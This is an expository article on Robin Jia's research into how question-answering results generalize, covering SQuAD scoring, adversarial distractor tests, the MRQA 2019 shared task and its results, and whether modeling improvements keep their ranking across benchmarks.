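# Robin Jia on generalization in question answering: MRQA 2019 and transfer across benchmarks

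## What it means for a question-answering result to generalize

Extractive question answering is a task in natural language processing in which a system receives a passage and a question about it, and answers by selecting a span, an unbroken stretch of words, from the passage. From 2016 onward, researchers built a series of large datasets for this task and competed for the top places on public leaderboards. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, has studied since 2017 how well such results hold outside the dataset they come from.

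Two papers that Jia co-wrote deal with that problem directly. *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition on Machine Reading for Question Answering (MRQA) that Jia helped to organize. Teams trained systems on six datasets, and the organizers tested them on twelve others. *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (Liu, Lee, Jia and Percy Liang, 2021; final version 2023) compares methods by training each one separately on each dataset.

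Jia was a doctoral student of Liang's at Stanford during the 2019 competition and had moved to Southern California by 2023. In between, he spent a year as a visiting researcher at Facebook AI Research, according to his homepage. He now focuses on large language models, according to USC Marshall's *Robin Jia* page.

### SQuAD and the scoring of answers

The best-known dataset for the task is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built it from 23,215 paragraphs in 536 articles, which they drew at random from 10,000 prominent English Wikipedia articles. Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, read each paragraph, wrote up to five questions about it and highlighted the answers. The interface blocked copying from the paragraph and reminded the workers to use their own words. For a paragraph about the weather, for example, one question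 was what causes precipitation to fall, and the answer was "gravity". The dataset has 107,785 questions. Four fifths of the articles went into a training set, from which systems learn, and the rest into a development set and a private test set, which are used to evaluate them.

Jia and Pranav Rajpurkar later shared first authorship of SQuAD 2.0 (2018), which adds questions that look answerable but have no answer in the passage.

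Answers restricted to spans are easier to grade automatically than free-form answers. A model can still go wrong in many ways, since a 137-word passage, the average length in SQuAD, contains 9,453 possible spans. Many wrong spans are nearly right, so researchers report two scores.

NewsQA, a dataset of questions about CNN articles, includes the question "What does the like button allow?" The passage explains that Facebook's "Like" button lets the company follow people from one website to another, and the reference answer is "Facebook to track people". If a system selects "track people", the scores differ.

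Exact match (EM) gives either full credit or none. The grading program strips punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the" from both answers and checks whether the remaining text is identical. Here the remaining text differs, so EM is 0.

F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the share of the predicted words that also occur in the reference: two out of two, or 1. Recall is the share of the reference words that also occur in the prediction: two out of four, or 0.5. F1 combines them:

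F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67

When a question has several reference answers, the program keeps the highest score that any of them gives. It then averages these scores over all questions, and papers usually report the average on a scale from 0 to 100.

Neither EM nor F1 measures understanding. In this example, the single word "Facebook" would earn an F1 of 0.4 although it doesn't answer the question. EM can be too strict, even for human answers. When Rajpurkar and colleagues graded one crowdworker's answers against the others', EM was 77.0 and F1 was 86.8. Most of the mismatches came from optional words, as when one person marked "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". Scores from the two studies discussed here can't be compared directly, because Fisch and colleagues ranked systems by F1 and Liu and colleagues used EM.

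### Doubts about the leaderboard

SQuAD scores rose fast. The simple statistical model that Rajpurkar and colleagues published with the data in June 2016 had an F1 of 51.0. Within months, Adam Trischler and colleagues reported 77.8 for the best published system in *NewsQA* (2016) and offered their own dataset as a harder alternative. By August 2020, the best system on the leaderboard scored 95.4, above a human score of 91.2. The human score needs some caution, because Trischler and colleagues measured human performance at 80.7 using a different procedure, and Jia (2020) points out in his doctoral thesis, *Building Robust Natural Language Processing Systems*, that people had one fewer reference answer to match than the systems did.

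In January 2018 CNN ran the headline "Computers are getting better than humans at reading", which Jia cites in his thesis as a conclusion that results on SQuAD did not warrant. SQuAD covers one particular mix of documents and questions, he argues, and the leading systems did well by "specializing heavily to the datasets on which they are trained and evaluated". The workshop that hosted the 2019 competition started from the same concern. Its organizers wrote in MRQA's *Machine Reading for Question Answering* (2019) that models were "still primarily evaluated on in-domain accuracy".

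Test questions are in-domain if they come from the same source as the training questions, and out-of-domain if they come from a different one. An in-domain test checks that a system has learned more than the individual questions it trained on. But if SQuAD's question writers had a habit that gives answers away, it would appear in both the training and test questions, and a system could score well by exploiting it.

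Jia had helped to show that this happens in practice. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested sixteen published systems on SQuAD paragraphs with one distracting sentence added at the end. A program changed names, numbers or adjectives in the question and turned the result into a statement with a false answer, and crowdworkers fixed the grammar. For example, they added "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" to a paragraph about Nikola Tesla's move to Prague in 1880, and a system that had answered "Prague" now answered "Chicago". The systems' average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Human F1 fell by 13.1 points on the same test, largely because of ordinary mistakes.

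Ordinary data from another source can lower a system's score as much as those sentences, which were designed to mislead it. In his thesis, Jia cites an experiment by Dani Yogatama and colleagues with BERT, a network that Google trained on large amounts of general text and that others adapt to particular tasks. After training on SQuAD, BERT had an F1 of 86.5 on SQuAD's development set. The same system scored 35.6 on TriviaQA, which has the same format but takes its questions from trivia competitions and its passages from the web.

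Liu and colleagues raise a separate worry, about how researchers choose methods. Researchers developed many question-answering methods on a handful of benchmarks with popular leaderboards. (A benchmark is a paired training set and test set used to compare methods.) Years of tuning on SQuAD could have unintentionally produced improvements that help on SQuAD and hardly anywhere else.

### Three questions that sound alike

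Liu and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "model", a system and a modeling approach. A system is one trained model with fixed parameters, a function that takes a passage and a question and returns an answer. A modeling approach is an architecture plus a training procedure, which together form a function that takes a training set and returns a system. For example, BERT with its usual training recipe is one modeling approach, and training it on SQuAD produces a different system than training it on TriviaQA.

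The TriviaQA result shows why it helps to distinguish an approach from a particular trained system. The SQuAD-trained system scored 35.6 on TriviaQA, but Yogatama and colleagues also trained the same architecture on a mixture of data that included TriviaQA, and it scored 72.5. So the approach could handle TriviaQA, but the system trained only on SQuAD did not generalize to it.

Asking whether a result generalizes can therefore mean at least three things:

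- Does a system keep its accuracy on data from a new source?
- Do several systems keep their order, from best to worst, on data from a new source?
- Do several modeling approaches keep their order when researchers retrain each of them on the new benchmark?

The answers can differ, as a table of invented F1 scores for three imaginary approaches shows.

| Approach (invented scores) | Original test set | New test set, no retraining | New test set, after retraining |
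|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 62 | 75 |
| B | 85 | 57 | 78 |
| C | 78 | 49 | 66 |

Without retraining, every system loses 28 or 29 points, which is a problem for anyone who planned to use one of them on the new data. The ranking is still A, B, C, so a person who had picked A from the original leaderboard would still have the best of the three. After retraining, B overtakes A. A researcher with training data for the new benchmark would therefore do better with B, but could not have predicted this from the first two columns.

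In practice, rankings are usually only partly preserved. The 2017 study scored sixteen systems on ordinary SQuAD questions and on one version of the test that added the same sentences for every system. In 33 of the 120 possible pairs, the system that was ahead on the ordinary questions fell behind on the altered ones. One system dropped from second place to tenth, while a version of Mnemonic Reader, a network from 2017, rose from seventh to first. Jia and Liang suspected that Mnemonic Reader benefited from a component that links distant parts of a paragraph, but they did not test this. Many of the other reversals are weaker evidence, because the top twelve systems started within six points of each other and small gaps can reverse by chance in a sample of 1,000 questions.

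Low accuracy on new data can also have several explanations. The system may have relied on shortcuts peculiar to its training set, the new questions may be harder for everyone, or the training data may have contained nothing that could prepare the system for them. In his thesis, Jia writes that it is "not always clear" that the training data holds enough information for a system to succeed on a new source, and he considers it a more attainable goal for a system to abstain when it is likely to be wrong. In a 2022 talk at UC Irvine, he also proposed a harder kind of test, "likelihood splits", a way to build benchmarks that measure how systems do on the rare examples in a data distribution.

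A model that scores well on a new test after retraining may only have become familiar with that test. Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF, a widely used network of the time, on SQuAD questions with distracting sentences added. Its F1 on the distractor test rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they changed the set of false answers and moved the distracting sentence to the start of the paragraph, the retrained model scored 39.2, against 34.3 for the original model. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the original set of false answers.

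In the 2019 competition, the organizers measured the accuracy and ranking of finished systems by running each team's system on datasets outside its training data. Liu and colleagues studied the ranking of modeling approaches. They trained each approach on a benchmark's training set and tested it on the same benchmark's test set, so every test was in-domain. Even if two benchmarks ranked the approaches identically, the trained systems could still fail badly outside their training data. Liu and colleagues chose this question because, as they put it, "research value often comes not from the systems themselves" but from the underlying techniques, which other researchers can train on their own data.

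## MRQA 2019: testing trained systems on unseen datasets

The MRQA shared task ran from May to August 2019. Ten teams submitted systems for the final evaluation.

### Eighteen datasets in one format

Fisch and colleagues converted 18 existing English datasets to the format of SQuAD and divided them into three groups:

- **Training:** SQuAD, NewsQA, TriviaQA, SearchQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. Teams could not use any other question-answering data for training.
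- **Development:** BioASQ, DROP, DuoRC, RACE, RelationExtraction and TextbookQA. Teams received some questions from these to check their systems with, but not to train on.
- **Hidden:** BioProcess, ComplexWebQuestions, MCTest, QAMR, QAST and TREC. Teams did not know which datasets these were.

The passages range from children's stories in MCTest to transcripts of lectures on speech processing in QAST. The questions also come from different sources. Natural Questions contains queries people typed into Google, while a program produced the RelationExtraction questions from templates such as "Where was x educated at?" SQuAD's question writers had the passage in front of them, whereas DuoRC's writers had read a film's plot summary on Wikipedia, and the system has to find the answer in IMDb's summary of the same film.

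The organizers ranked systems by their average F1 over the 12 held-out datasets (development and hidden), weighting each dataset equally. Most had about 1,500 test questions, but BioProcess had 219 and QAST had 220, so a question in either of these counted about seven times as much as one in a 1,500-question dataset.

The common format left out parts of the original datasets. To save computation, the organizers cut passages to their first 800 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks). They removed unanswerable questions from NewsQA and DuoRC, and removed questions from DROP if the numerical answer did not appear in the passage. They left out the distracting paragraphs that make HotpotQA harder. For multiple-choice datasets such as RACE, they discarded the options and kept only questions whose correct answer appeared in the passage. They looked into generating unanswerable questions automatically,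 but found that this would add too much noise. Every passage in the competition therefore contained an answer, which isn't the case in everyday use. Scores on this version of DROP also aren't comparable with scores on the original.

### The results

The table shows average F1 for nine of the ten submissions and for the organizers' two baselines, which use the smaller and larger versions of BERT. The in-domain scores are for questions that the organizers held out from the training datasets.

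| Entry | Pre-trained model | Training datasets | Development datasets | Hidden datasets | All 12 held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Net (Baidu) | XLNet and ERNIE 2.0 | 84.1 | 68.9 | 76.1 | 72.5 |
| Delphi (Apple) | XLNet | 82.3 | 66.9 | 74.6 | 70.8 |
| FT_XLNet (Harbin Institute of Technology) | XLNet | 82.9 | 66.7 | 74.4 | 70.5 |
| HLTC (Hong Kong University of Science and Technology) | XLNet | 81.0 | 65.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |
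| BERT-cased-whole-word (AI2) | BERT | 79.4 | 61.4 | 71.2 | 66.3 |
| CLER (Fuji Xerox) | BERT-Large | 80.2 | 62.5 | 69.7 | 66.1 |
| Adv. Train (42Maru and Samsung) | BERT-Large | 76.8 | 57.9 | 66.5 | 62.2 |
| Organizers' baseline | BERT-Large | 76.3 | 57.4 | 66.1 | 61.8 |
| BERT-Multi-Finetune (Beijing Language and Culture University) | BERT | 74.2 | 56.0 | 64.7 | 60.3 |
| Organizers' baseline | BERT-Base | 74.7 | 54.6 | 62.4 | 58.5 |
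| HierAtt (Alexandria University) | BERT-Base | 71.1 | 50.5 | 61.7 | 56.1 |

D-Net won with an out-of-domain score of 72.5, 10.7 points above the BERT-Large baseline. It also had the highest in-domain score, 84.1 against the baseline's 76.3. Entries in the table with higher in-domain scores generally had higher out-of-domain scores too. Only three of the 55 possible pairs of entries change order between the two scores, and the entries in each of those pairs are less than two points apart.

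The relationship is tight enough to predict the score of the winner, D-Net. A straight line fitted to the other ten entries uses only D-Net's in-domain score to predict 72.3 on the held-out datasets. D-Net was better all round, and there is no sign in these averages that it was unusually good with unfamiliar data.

Every entry did better on the hidden datasets than on the development ones. The hidden questions were probably easier, since the baselines show the same difference. D-Net's lead over BERT-Large was 11.5 points on the development datasets and 10.0 on the hidden ones, so it kept most of its advantage on data that Baidu's team could not have tuned for.

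D-Net improved most over the BERT-Large baseline on DROP, from 43.5 to 61.5, and least on RelationExtraction, from 84.7 to 89.0. It came first on ten of the 12 datasets. A system with a higher average can still do worse on a particular kind of text. AI2's system beat the BERT-Large baseline by 4.5 points overall but scored lower on DuoRC (53.5 against 55.1) and TextbookQA.

### What helped

The choice of pre-trained model seems to have mattered most. The top four entries all used XLNet, which was newer than BERT, and Fisch and colleagues attribute a significant gain to XLNet alone. But XLNet can't be the whole explanation. Baidu's team credited it with better results on datasets that need discrete reasoning, such as DROP, yet HLTC scored only 51.1 on DROP with XLNet, while Delphi scored 58.9.

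Apple's team found that systems trained on SearchQA or TriviaQA did relatively badly on all the evaluation datasets, and that using fewer examples from those two raised the overall score. The Hong Kong team found that each development dataset resembled one or two of the training datasets, which is a reason to train on all six. Training on a mix of the six worked better than training on them one after another.

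Apple's team also improved its system by training on negative examples, which are parts of a passage that do not contain the answer. BERT reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so the baseline splits longer passages into overlapping windows. It trains only on windows that contain the answer, but at test time it has to choose the best span from all of them. This mismatch probably explains why negative examples helped. Adding them, and letting the system respond that a window has no answer, raised F1 by up to 1.5 points on the development datasets and up to 4 points in-domain.

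Other techniques helped less. Baidu and Fuji Xerox both reported modest gains from ensembling, which combines the predictions of several models but requires more computation. Fuji Xerox gained 0.7 points on the development datasets by also training on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Baidu tried this too but saw no improvement in its best model.

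The team from 42Maru and Samsung used adversarial training to improve generalization. They trained a second network to predict which dataset a question came from, using the question-answering system's internal representations, and trained the system to make those predictions fail. This was meant to leave only features that the datasets have in common. The method added 1.9 F1 to BERT-Base but only 0.4 to the stronger BERT-Large, and it lowered the score on some datasets. In this competition, using a generally better model improved out-of-domain accuracy far more than adversarial training did.

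### Was the baseline only short of data?

Fisch and colleagues wanted to know whether the BERT-Large baseline lagged behind D-Net only because its training data contained nothing similar to the test datasets. They fine-tuned the baseline (trained it further) on the development questions of one dataset at a time, about 1,500 questions for most datasets, and then tested it on the same dataset's test questions. If so few examples had been enough for the baseline to catch up with D-Net, missing data would have been the likelier explanation.

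The baseline's F1 rose by 4.6 points overall, to about 62, while D-Net scored 68.9 without any training on the target data. The baseline caught up with D-Net on only one of the six datasets, RelationExtraction, which covers a limited number of relations, so a few examples help a lot. It also had the most development questions, 2,948. Fisch and colleagues concluded that D-Net was the stronger model overall. The comparison favored the baseline, which makes the remaining gap more convincing, but it doesn't show how the baseline would perform with tens of thousands of target examples.

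### Changing only the passages

D-Net's score was 11.6 points lower on the held-out datasets than on the training ones, but unfamiliar data may not explain the whole drop. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* that the MRQA datasets differ in too many ways at once: the passages, the people who wrote the questions, and the way they wrote them. Some datasets are also harder for people, whose F1 is about 10 points lower on NewsQA than on SQuAD. Fisch and colleagues reported no human scores on the converted datasets, so the competition results don't show how much of the 11.6 points comes from harder questions. This problem matters less for the ranking, because all the systems answered the same questions.

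Miller and colleagues built four new test sets that matched SQuAD as closely as possible except in the source of the passages. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang gave them the original software for creating SQuAD, and Miller's team kept the crowdworkers' instructions, interface and hourly pay (adjusted for inflation) the same. They then ran more than 100 systems from the SQuAD leaderboard on the new questions. To compare the systems with humans, they answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, after practicing on 500 SQuAD questions.

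| Source of the passages | Questions | Average drop in F1, systems | Average drop in F1, humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (new articles) | 7,938 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| New York Times | 10,065 | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit posts | 9,803 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon product reviews | 9,885 | 17.4 | 3.0 |

In the Wikipedia row, scores barely changed between SQuAD's test set and new questions of the same kind. This is evidence against the worry that years of leaderboard competition had fitted systems to the particular questions in that test set. If they had, scores should have fallen on the new questions, especially for the most recent systems.

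The Reddit and Amazon rows are better evidence of a generalization failure than the MRQA averages. Human scores fell about as much there as on the new Wikipedia questions, so harder questions can't account for most of the systems' drop. Miller and colleagues also checked whether the new sets had different types of answers, different sentence structures or a greater need for reasoning, but none of these explained more than a small part of the drop.

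The systems ranked in mostly the same order on the new test sets as on SQuAD. On each new set, a linear fit to SQuAD scores explained at least 89% of the variation in F1. On Amazon reviews, each extra point on SQuAD corresponded to about 1.4 extra points. There were exceptions, such as an XLNet system that ranked first on SQuAD but fifth on Amazon.

Miller and colleagues also ran some of the MRQA systems on these test sets. Apple's Delphi beat every SQuAD-trained system on Reddit and Amazon, by more than its SQuAD score would predict. Many other MRQA systems did little or no better than SQuAD-trained systems with similar SQuAD scores, and all of them scored well below humans. Training on six datasets can evidently help, but not reliably, and Miller and colleagues could not determine what made the difference.

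### Which methods depart from the trend

In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) looked for methods that do better on new data than the trend predicts. They evaluated over 350 models, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 datasets. SQuAD was the in-domain dataset, and the other 15 were Miller and colleagues' four test sets and 11 datasets from MRQA.

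They measure effective robustness, which is a model's out-of-domain score minus the score that the trend among fully fine-tuned models predicts from its in-domain score. Applying the same idea to the 2019 table gives D-Net an advantage of about 0.2 points, since it scored 72.5 and its predicted score was 72.3.

Architecture and model size made no clear difference to this measure, and neither did methods that update only a small share of the parameters. RXF and FreeLB, two training methods designed for robustness, did not help either.

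Models that had learned less from SQuAD departed from the trend. Some answered with no examples (zero-shot), and others were given a few examples in their input without any change to their parameters (in-context learning). Both groups lost less on new datasets than fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score. For GPT models that Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned, effective robustness shrank as the number of training examples grew from 16 to 1,024.

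The best fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best in-context model, and about the same on the new datasets. The in-context model's score therefore dropped less between SQuAD and the new datasets, but this "robustness" was no reason to choose it over the fine-tuned model for unfamiliar text.

The finding suggested that, in general, models that need fewer in-domain examples should generalize better. Jia tested this idea with Nelson Liu, Ananya Kumar and Percy Liang in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (Liu, Kumar et al., 2023). The paper calls a model more sample-efficient if it reaches a given in-domain score with less training data. The researchers trained models on samples of different sizes and compared their out-of-domain scores at equal in-domain scores.

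Liu, Kumar and colleagues tested five sizes of BERT on extractive question answering, along with versions of a similar model, RoBERTa, pre-trained on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens. Larger models and more pre-training both reduced the number of examples needed. Neither improved average robustness, although more pre-training helped on one dataset, BioASQ. Larger models were more robust on a different task, judging whether a review is positive. The researchers conclude that gains in robustness depend heavily on the task and the dataset.

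This is consistent with the importance of XLNet in 2019, because a better pre-trained model can raise in-domain and out-of-domain scores together without changing effective robustness. It also doesn't overturn the zero-shot result for question answering, because the 2023 study tested prompting only on other tasks.

### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Those studies mostly used models that are now several generations old. More recent experiments are narrower and use models far smaller than today's leading ones, but they show that the problem still exists.

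A fine-tuned language model can still be much less accurate on unfamiliar sources than on familiar ones. In *Knowledge Extraction on Semi-Structured Content* (2025), a Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered questions about web pages. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was 98.2% in-domain and 81.0% out-of-domain. Fine-tuning still helped out-of-domain, where accuracy was 72.6% without it.

The MRQA datasets also remain in use. Kehelella and Dutta (2026) test *COFFEQA*, a method for training small models on a few examples, on five of the training datasets as in-domain data and three of the development datasets as out-of-domain data. In *Flexi-LoRA with Input-Adaptive Ranks*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the six MRQA training datasets. When they updated all its parameters, it averaged 56.2 F1 on the six development datasets, slightly below the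 57.4 of the 2019 BERT-Large baseline. It scored higher than the baseline on DROP (47.2 against 43.5) but much lower on DuoRC (45.2 against 55.1). The comparison is rough because the test questions may not be identical and Llama generates its answers instead of selecting a span. Still, a newer type of model evidently does not always transfer better at this size.

The link between in-domain and out-of-domain scores also reappeared, with a qualification, in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026). The paper mainly studies how unsafe behavior spreads after fine-tuning, but the researchers repeated their experiment on SQuAD. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, on 2,048 SQuAD questions, updating only a few neighboring layers at a time, and tested it on Miller and colleagues' sets and on translated SQuAD questions.

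After a standard transformation of the scores, most of the results again lay close to straight lines. The slope depended on which layers were updated. For a given change in SQuAD F1, out-of-domain F1 changed more when early layers were updated than when late layers were. Awadalla and colleagues had found that the usual ways of updating fewer parameters made no difference, so which parameters are updated may matter more than how many. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from one model and 256 test questions per dataset.

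A model's score on one out-of-domain dataset is a weak basis for predicting its score on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models from the OPT and OLMo2 families on natural language inference and tracked their scores on seven other datasets during training. Scores on different datasets tend to rise together because the model is improving, so the researchers removed the part of each score that in-domain accuracy predicts. The remaining correlations showed no consistent pattern, and the same two datasets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another. One version of OPT scored 86.0% on one out-of-domain dataset and 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%.

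The MRQA rankings look steadier than this partly because they include differences in overall quality, which Boglioni and colleagues deliberately removed. Their result comes from another task and may not carry over to question answering. They also could not establish whether the pre-training data for OPT and OLMo2 included the test data, a problem that is more serious for models trained on much of the web. The MRQA organizers could keep six datasets out of the fine-tuning data by not naming them, but this does not keep the same text out of a model's pre-training data.

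## Whether modeling improvements on one benchmark hold on others

Researchers who propose a new question-answering method usually show that it beats earlier ones on a popular benchmark such as SQuAD. Others then adopt it for their own data, assuming it will outperform earlier methods there too. Liu and colleagues tested this assumption by retraining the same 20 modeling approaches on each of several benchmarks and comparing the rankings.

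### Concurrence

Liu and colleagues use the word concurrence for the degree to which two benchmarks put the same modeling approaches in the same order. To define this formally, let EVAL(a, B) be the score of approach a on the test set of benchmark B after training on the training set of B. The concurrence of two benchmarks, B₁ and B₂, is the correlation between their lists of scores, taken over all the approaches being compared:

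concurrence(B₁, B₂) = CORR(EVAL(a, B₁), EVAL(a, B₂))

No system trained on one benchmark is tested on the other. BiDAF's scores on SQuAD and NewsQA, for example, come from two separately trained networks.

Liu and colleagues use EM as the score and report two correlations, Pearson's r and Kendall's τ. Pearson's r is high when the scores on one benchmark are close to a linear function of the scores on the other. Kendall's τ depends only on how each benchmark ranks the approaches. As a rough guideline, they count a τ above 0.8 as high concurrence. Twenty approaches form 190 pairs, so at a τ of 0.8 the two benchmarks rank 19 of those pairs in opposite orders.

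Four of the approaches are enough to show the calculation.

| Approach | EM on SQuAD | EM on NewsQA | EM on DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 67.4 | 43.5 | 51.4 |
| FusionNet | 72.9 | 49.0 | 57.8 |
| BERT-Base | 81.5 | 52.6 | 52.6 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 89.1 | 61.2 | 78.6 |

These four models form six pairs. All six are in the same order on NewsQA as on SQuAD, so τ is 1. On DROP, FusionNet beats BERT-Base by 5.2 points, although it trails by 8.6 points on SQuAD. The other five pairs keep their SQuAD order, so τ is 5/6 − 1/6, or about 0.67.

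τ doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores, so a reversal by five points counts the same as one by a tenth of a point. A perfect τ also doesn't mean an improvement is equally large on every benchmark. Replacing BiDAF with ALBERT-xxlarge adds 21.7 points on SQuAD but 17.7 on NewsQA.

### The experiment

The 20 approaches date from 2016 to 2020. Ten are older networks that do not build on a pre-trained model, such as BiDAF, QANet and FusionNet. Three of these appear twice, with and without extra input from programs that label parts of speech and names. The other ten fine-tune versions of BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and SpanBERT. Liu and colleagues' implementations scored within 2.1 points of the published SQuAD scores, where these were available, so implementation errors are unlikely to explain the results.

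The researchers trained each of the 20 approaches on 32 benchmarks, using six settings of the hyperparameters, which are choices such as the learning rate that a researcher fixes before training. One was the setting normally used for SQuAD and the other five were random. This made 3,840 runs in total.

Six of the benchmarks contain questions written by people: SQuAD, NewsQA, Natural Questions, DROP, HotpotQA and QAMR. The others are reduced, fill-in-the-blank or artificial. Four of the six are in the MRQA format. Passages average 25 tokens in QAMR and 599 in NewsQA. SQuAD's question writers reused many words from the passages, while NewsQA's writers saw only bullet-point summaries of their passages.

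The benchmarks also test different skills. HotpotQA includes the question of which city is home to Paul Quinn College and lies on the Brazos River between Dallas and Austin. One paragraph places the college in Waco, and another gives Waco's location. DROP focuses on numerical reasoning. For example, one question about a report on a football game is which team allowed the most points in the first half.

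Despite these differences, most pairs of benchmarks ranked the 20 approaches similarly. The table gives τ for each pair.

| | NewsQA | Natural Questions | DROP | HotpotQA | QAMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| NewsQA | | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Natural Questions | | | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| DROP | | | | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| HotpotQA | | | | | 0.89 |

SQuAD and QAMR agree most closely, with six of the 190 pairs reversed. All three values below 0.8 involve DROP. The lowest is 0.69, between DROP and Natural Questions, where 29 pairs are reversed.

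Much of DROP's disagreement with the other benchmarks comes from BERT-Base, which beats all ten older networks on SQuAD but loses to eight of them on DROP. These eight pairs are more than a third of the 22 pairs whose order differs between SQuAD and DROP. Without BERT-Base, τ would rise to 0.84 between DROP and SQuAD and to 0.86 between DROP and HotpotQA, but only to 0.75 between DROP and Natural Questions. The scores alone don't show whether BERT-Base is weak on this kind of text or its training went badly.

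### Why the rankings agree

Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations, which could both be true. One is that almost all of these benchmarks require a system to work out who did what to whom (predicate-argument structure), even those presented as tests of something more specialized. The other is that a method that improves at this also tends to improve at other skills, such as combining facts from two paragraphs.

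If the first explanation is right, the benchmarks are less different than their descriptions suggest. The MRQA version of DROP supports this somewhat, because converting it to the common format removed much of the arithmetic. The high concurrence between DROP and NewsQA therefore doesn't show that models that get better at ordinary reading also get better at calculation.

The researchers conclude that the improvements they studied "largely hold across different benchmarks", even though research focused on only a few of them for years. They liken this to a 2019 computer vision result by Simon Kornblith and colleagues, who found that gains on ImageNet, a large set of labeled images, correlated well with gains on other image benchmarks.

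### Objections

The inventors of all 20 approaches first tested them on SQuAD, so they are a good sample for detecting tricks that work only on SQuAD, since such tricks would probably have ended up in methods like these. But a method that helps on DROP but not on SQuAD had little chance of being included. The study therefore supports the claim that methods that succeed on SQuAD usually succeed on other benchmarks, but it is much weaker evidence that SQuAD would reveal every useful method. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other approaches or benchmarks could have led to different results.

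They also acknowledge that the usual SQuAD hyperparameters may suit some approaches better than others on new data. Tuning every approach on every benchmark would have been impractical, and they consider the five random settings sufficient coverage. Uneven tuning would probably add noise to the scores and make the rankings agree less, so it does not obviously explain high concurrence.

A bigger problem is the gap between the two generations of methods. The worst pre-trained model scores 81.5 on SQuAD, and the best older network scores 73.0. Of the 190 pairs of methods, 100 compare an older network with a pre-trained model, and the pre-trained model wins all 100 on every benchmark except DROP. Even if the order within each generation were random, these 100 pairs would give an average τ of about 0.53.

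Liu and colleagues reply that concurrence is also high within each group. The EM scores in their appendix support this for the pre-trained models but much less for the older networks. The table shows τ with SQuAD, and its last two columns are calculated from the appendix scores.

| Benchmark compared with SQuAD | All 20 approaches | 10 older networks | 10 pre-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAMR | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
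| HotpotQA | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| NewsQA | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Natural Questions | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.91 |
| DROP | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.82 |

For the older networks, none of the five values reaches the guideline of 0.8. Some of the reversals are probably noise, since these networks score within 3.4 points of each other on Natural Questions. Others are harder to dismiss as noise. For example, FusionNet beats RaSoR, a network from 2016, by 8.0 points on SQuAD but trails it by 0.4 on Natural Questions.

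The main conclusion holds, but more narrowly. Switching to pre-trained models improved results on all six benchmarks, except for BERT-Base on DROP, and the ranking among pre-trained models was fairly stable. Smaller improvements among the older networks carried over to other benchmarks less reliably.

### Rankings of released language models

Researchers now usually test a released language model directly on many benchmarks instead of training a separate system for each one, so a ranking also depends on what each developer put into its model's training data.

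Agreement between benchmarks varies widely under these conditions. For mathematics, *Benchmark^2* (2026) reports τ from about 0.62 to 0.99. The paper attributes the lowest values, which involve AIME 2024, to that benchmark's unusual difficulty. AIME 2024 also has only 30 questions, so chance may have contributed.

Model rankings can differ even more between benchmarks for the same skill. CTI-Bench and AthenaBench both test whether models can score software vulnerabilities and attribute cyberattacks. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compared the same ten models on both and reports a τ of 0.29 for scoring vulnerabilities and 0.24 for attributing attacks. The two benchmarks use incompatible rules to extract and grade answers, so the differences may have little to do with the models' abilities.

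In a larger comparison, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. For capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, model rankings often correlated as strongly between benchmarks for different skills as between benchmarks for the same skill. Rankings on HotpotQA and SQuAD likewise largely agreed, despite the benchmarks' different stated focuses. However, safety benchmarks described as measuring the same thing often correlated only weakly.

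Large differences between models are easier to predict than small ones. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a method that fills in a model's missing benchmark scores from the available ones. When two models were at least five points apart on a benchmark, the method ranked them correctly 92.1% of the time.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Unequal preparation may explain part of the disagreement. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared models trained before and after November 2023, adjusting for pre-training compute. The 56 models had 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The newer ones scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. After the researchers fine-tuned all the models on the same data for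 each task, the differences shrank to about half a point and were no longer statistically significant.

To check their explanation, they fine-tuned copies of only the older models on the task data. This produced a gap between the copies and the originals much like the one between newer and older models, and fine-tuning both groups further removed it. The newer models had apparently been trained more on the kind of task in the test. This could happen without leaked test questions, for example if developers include question-and-answer data in pre-training.

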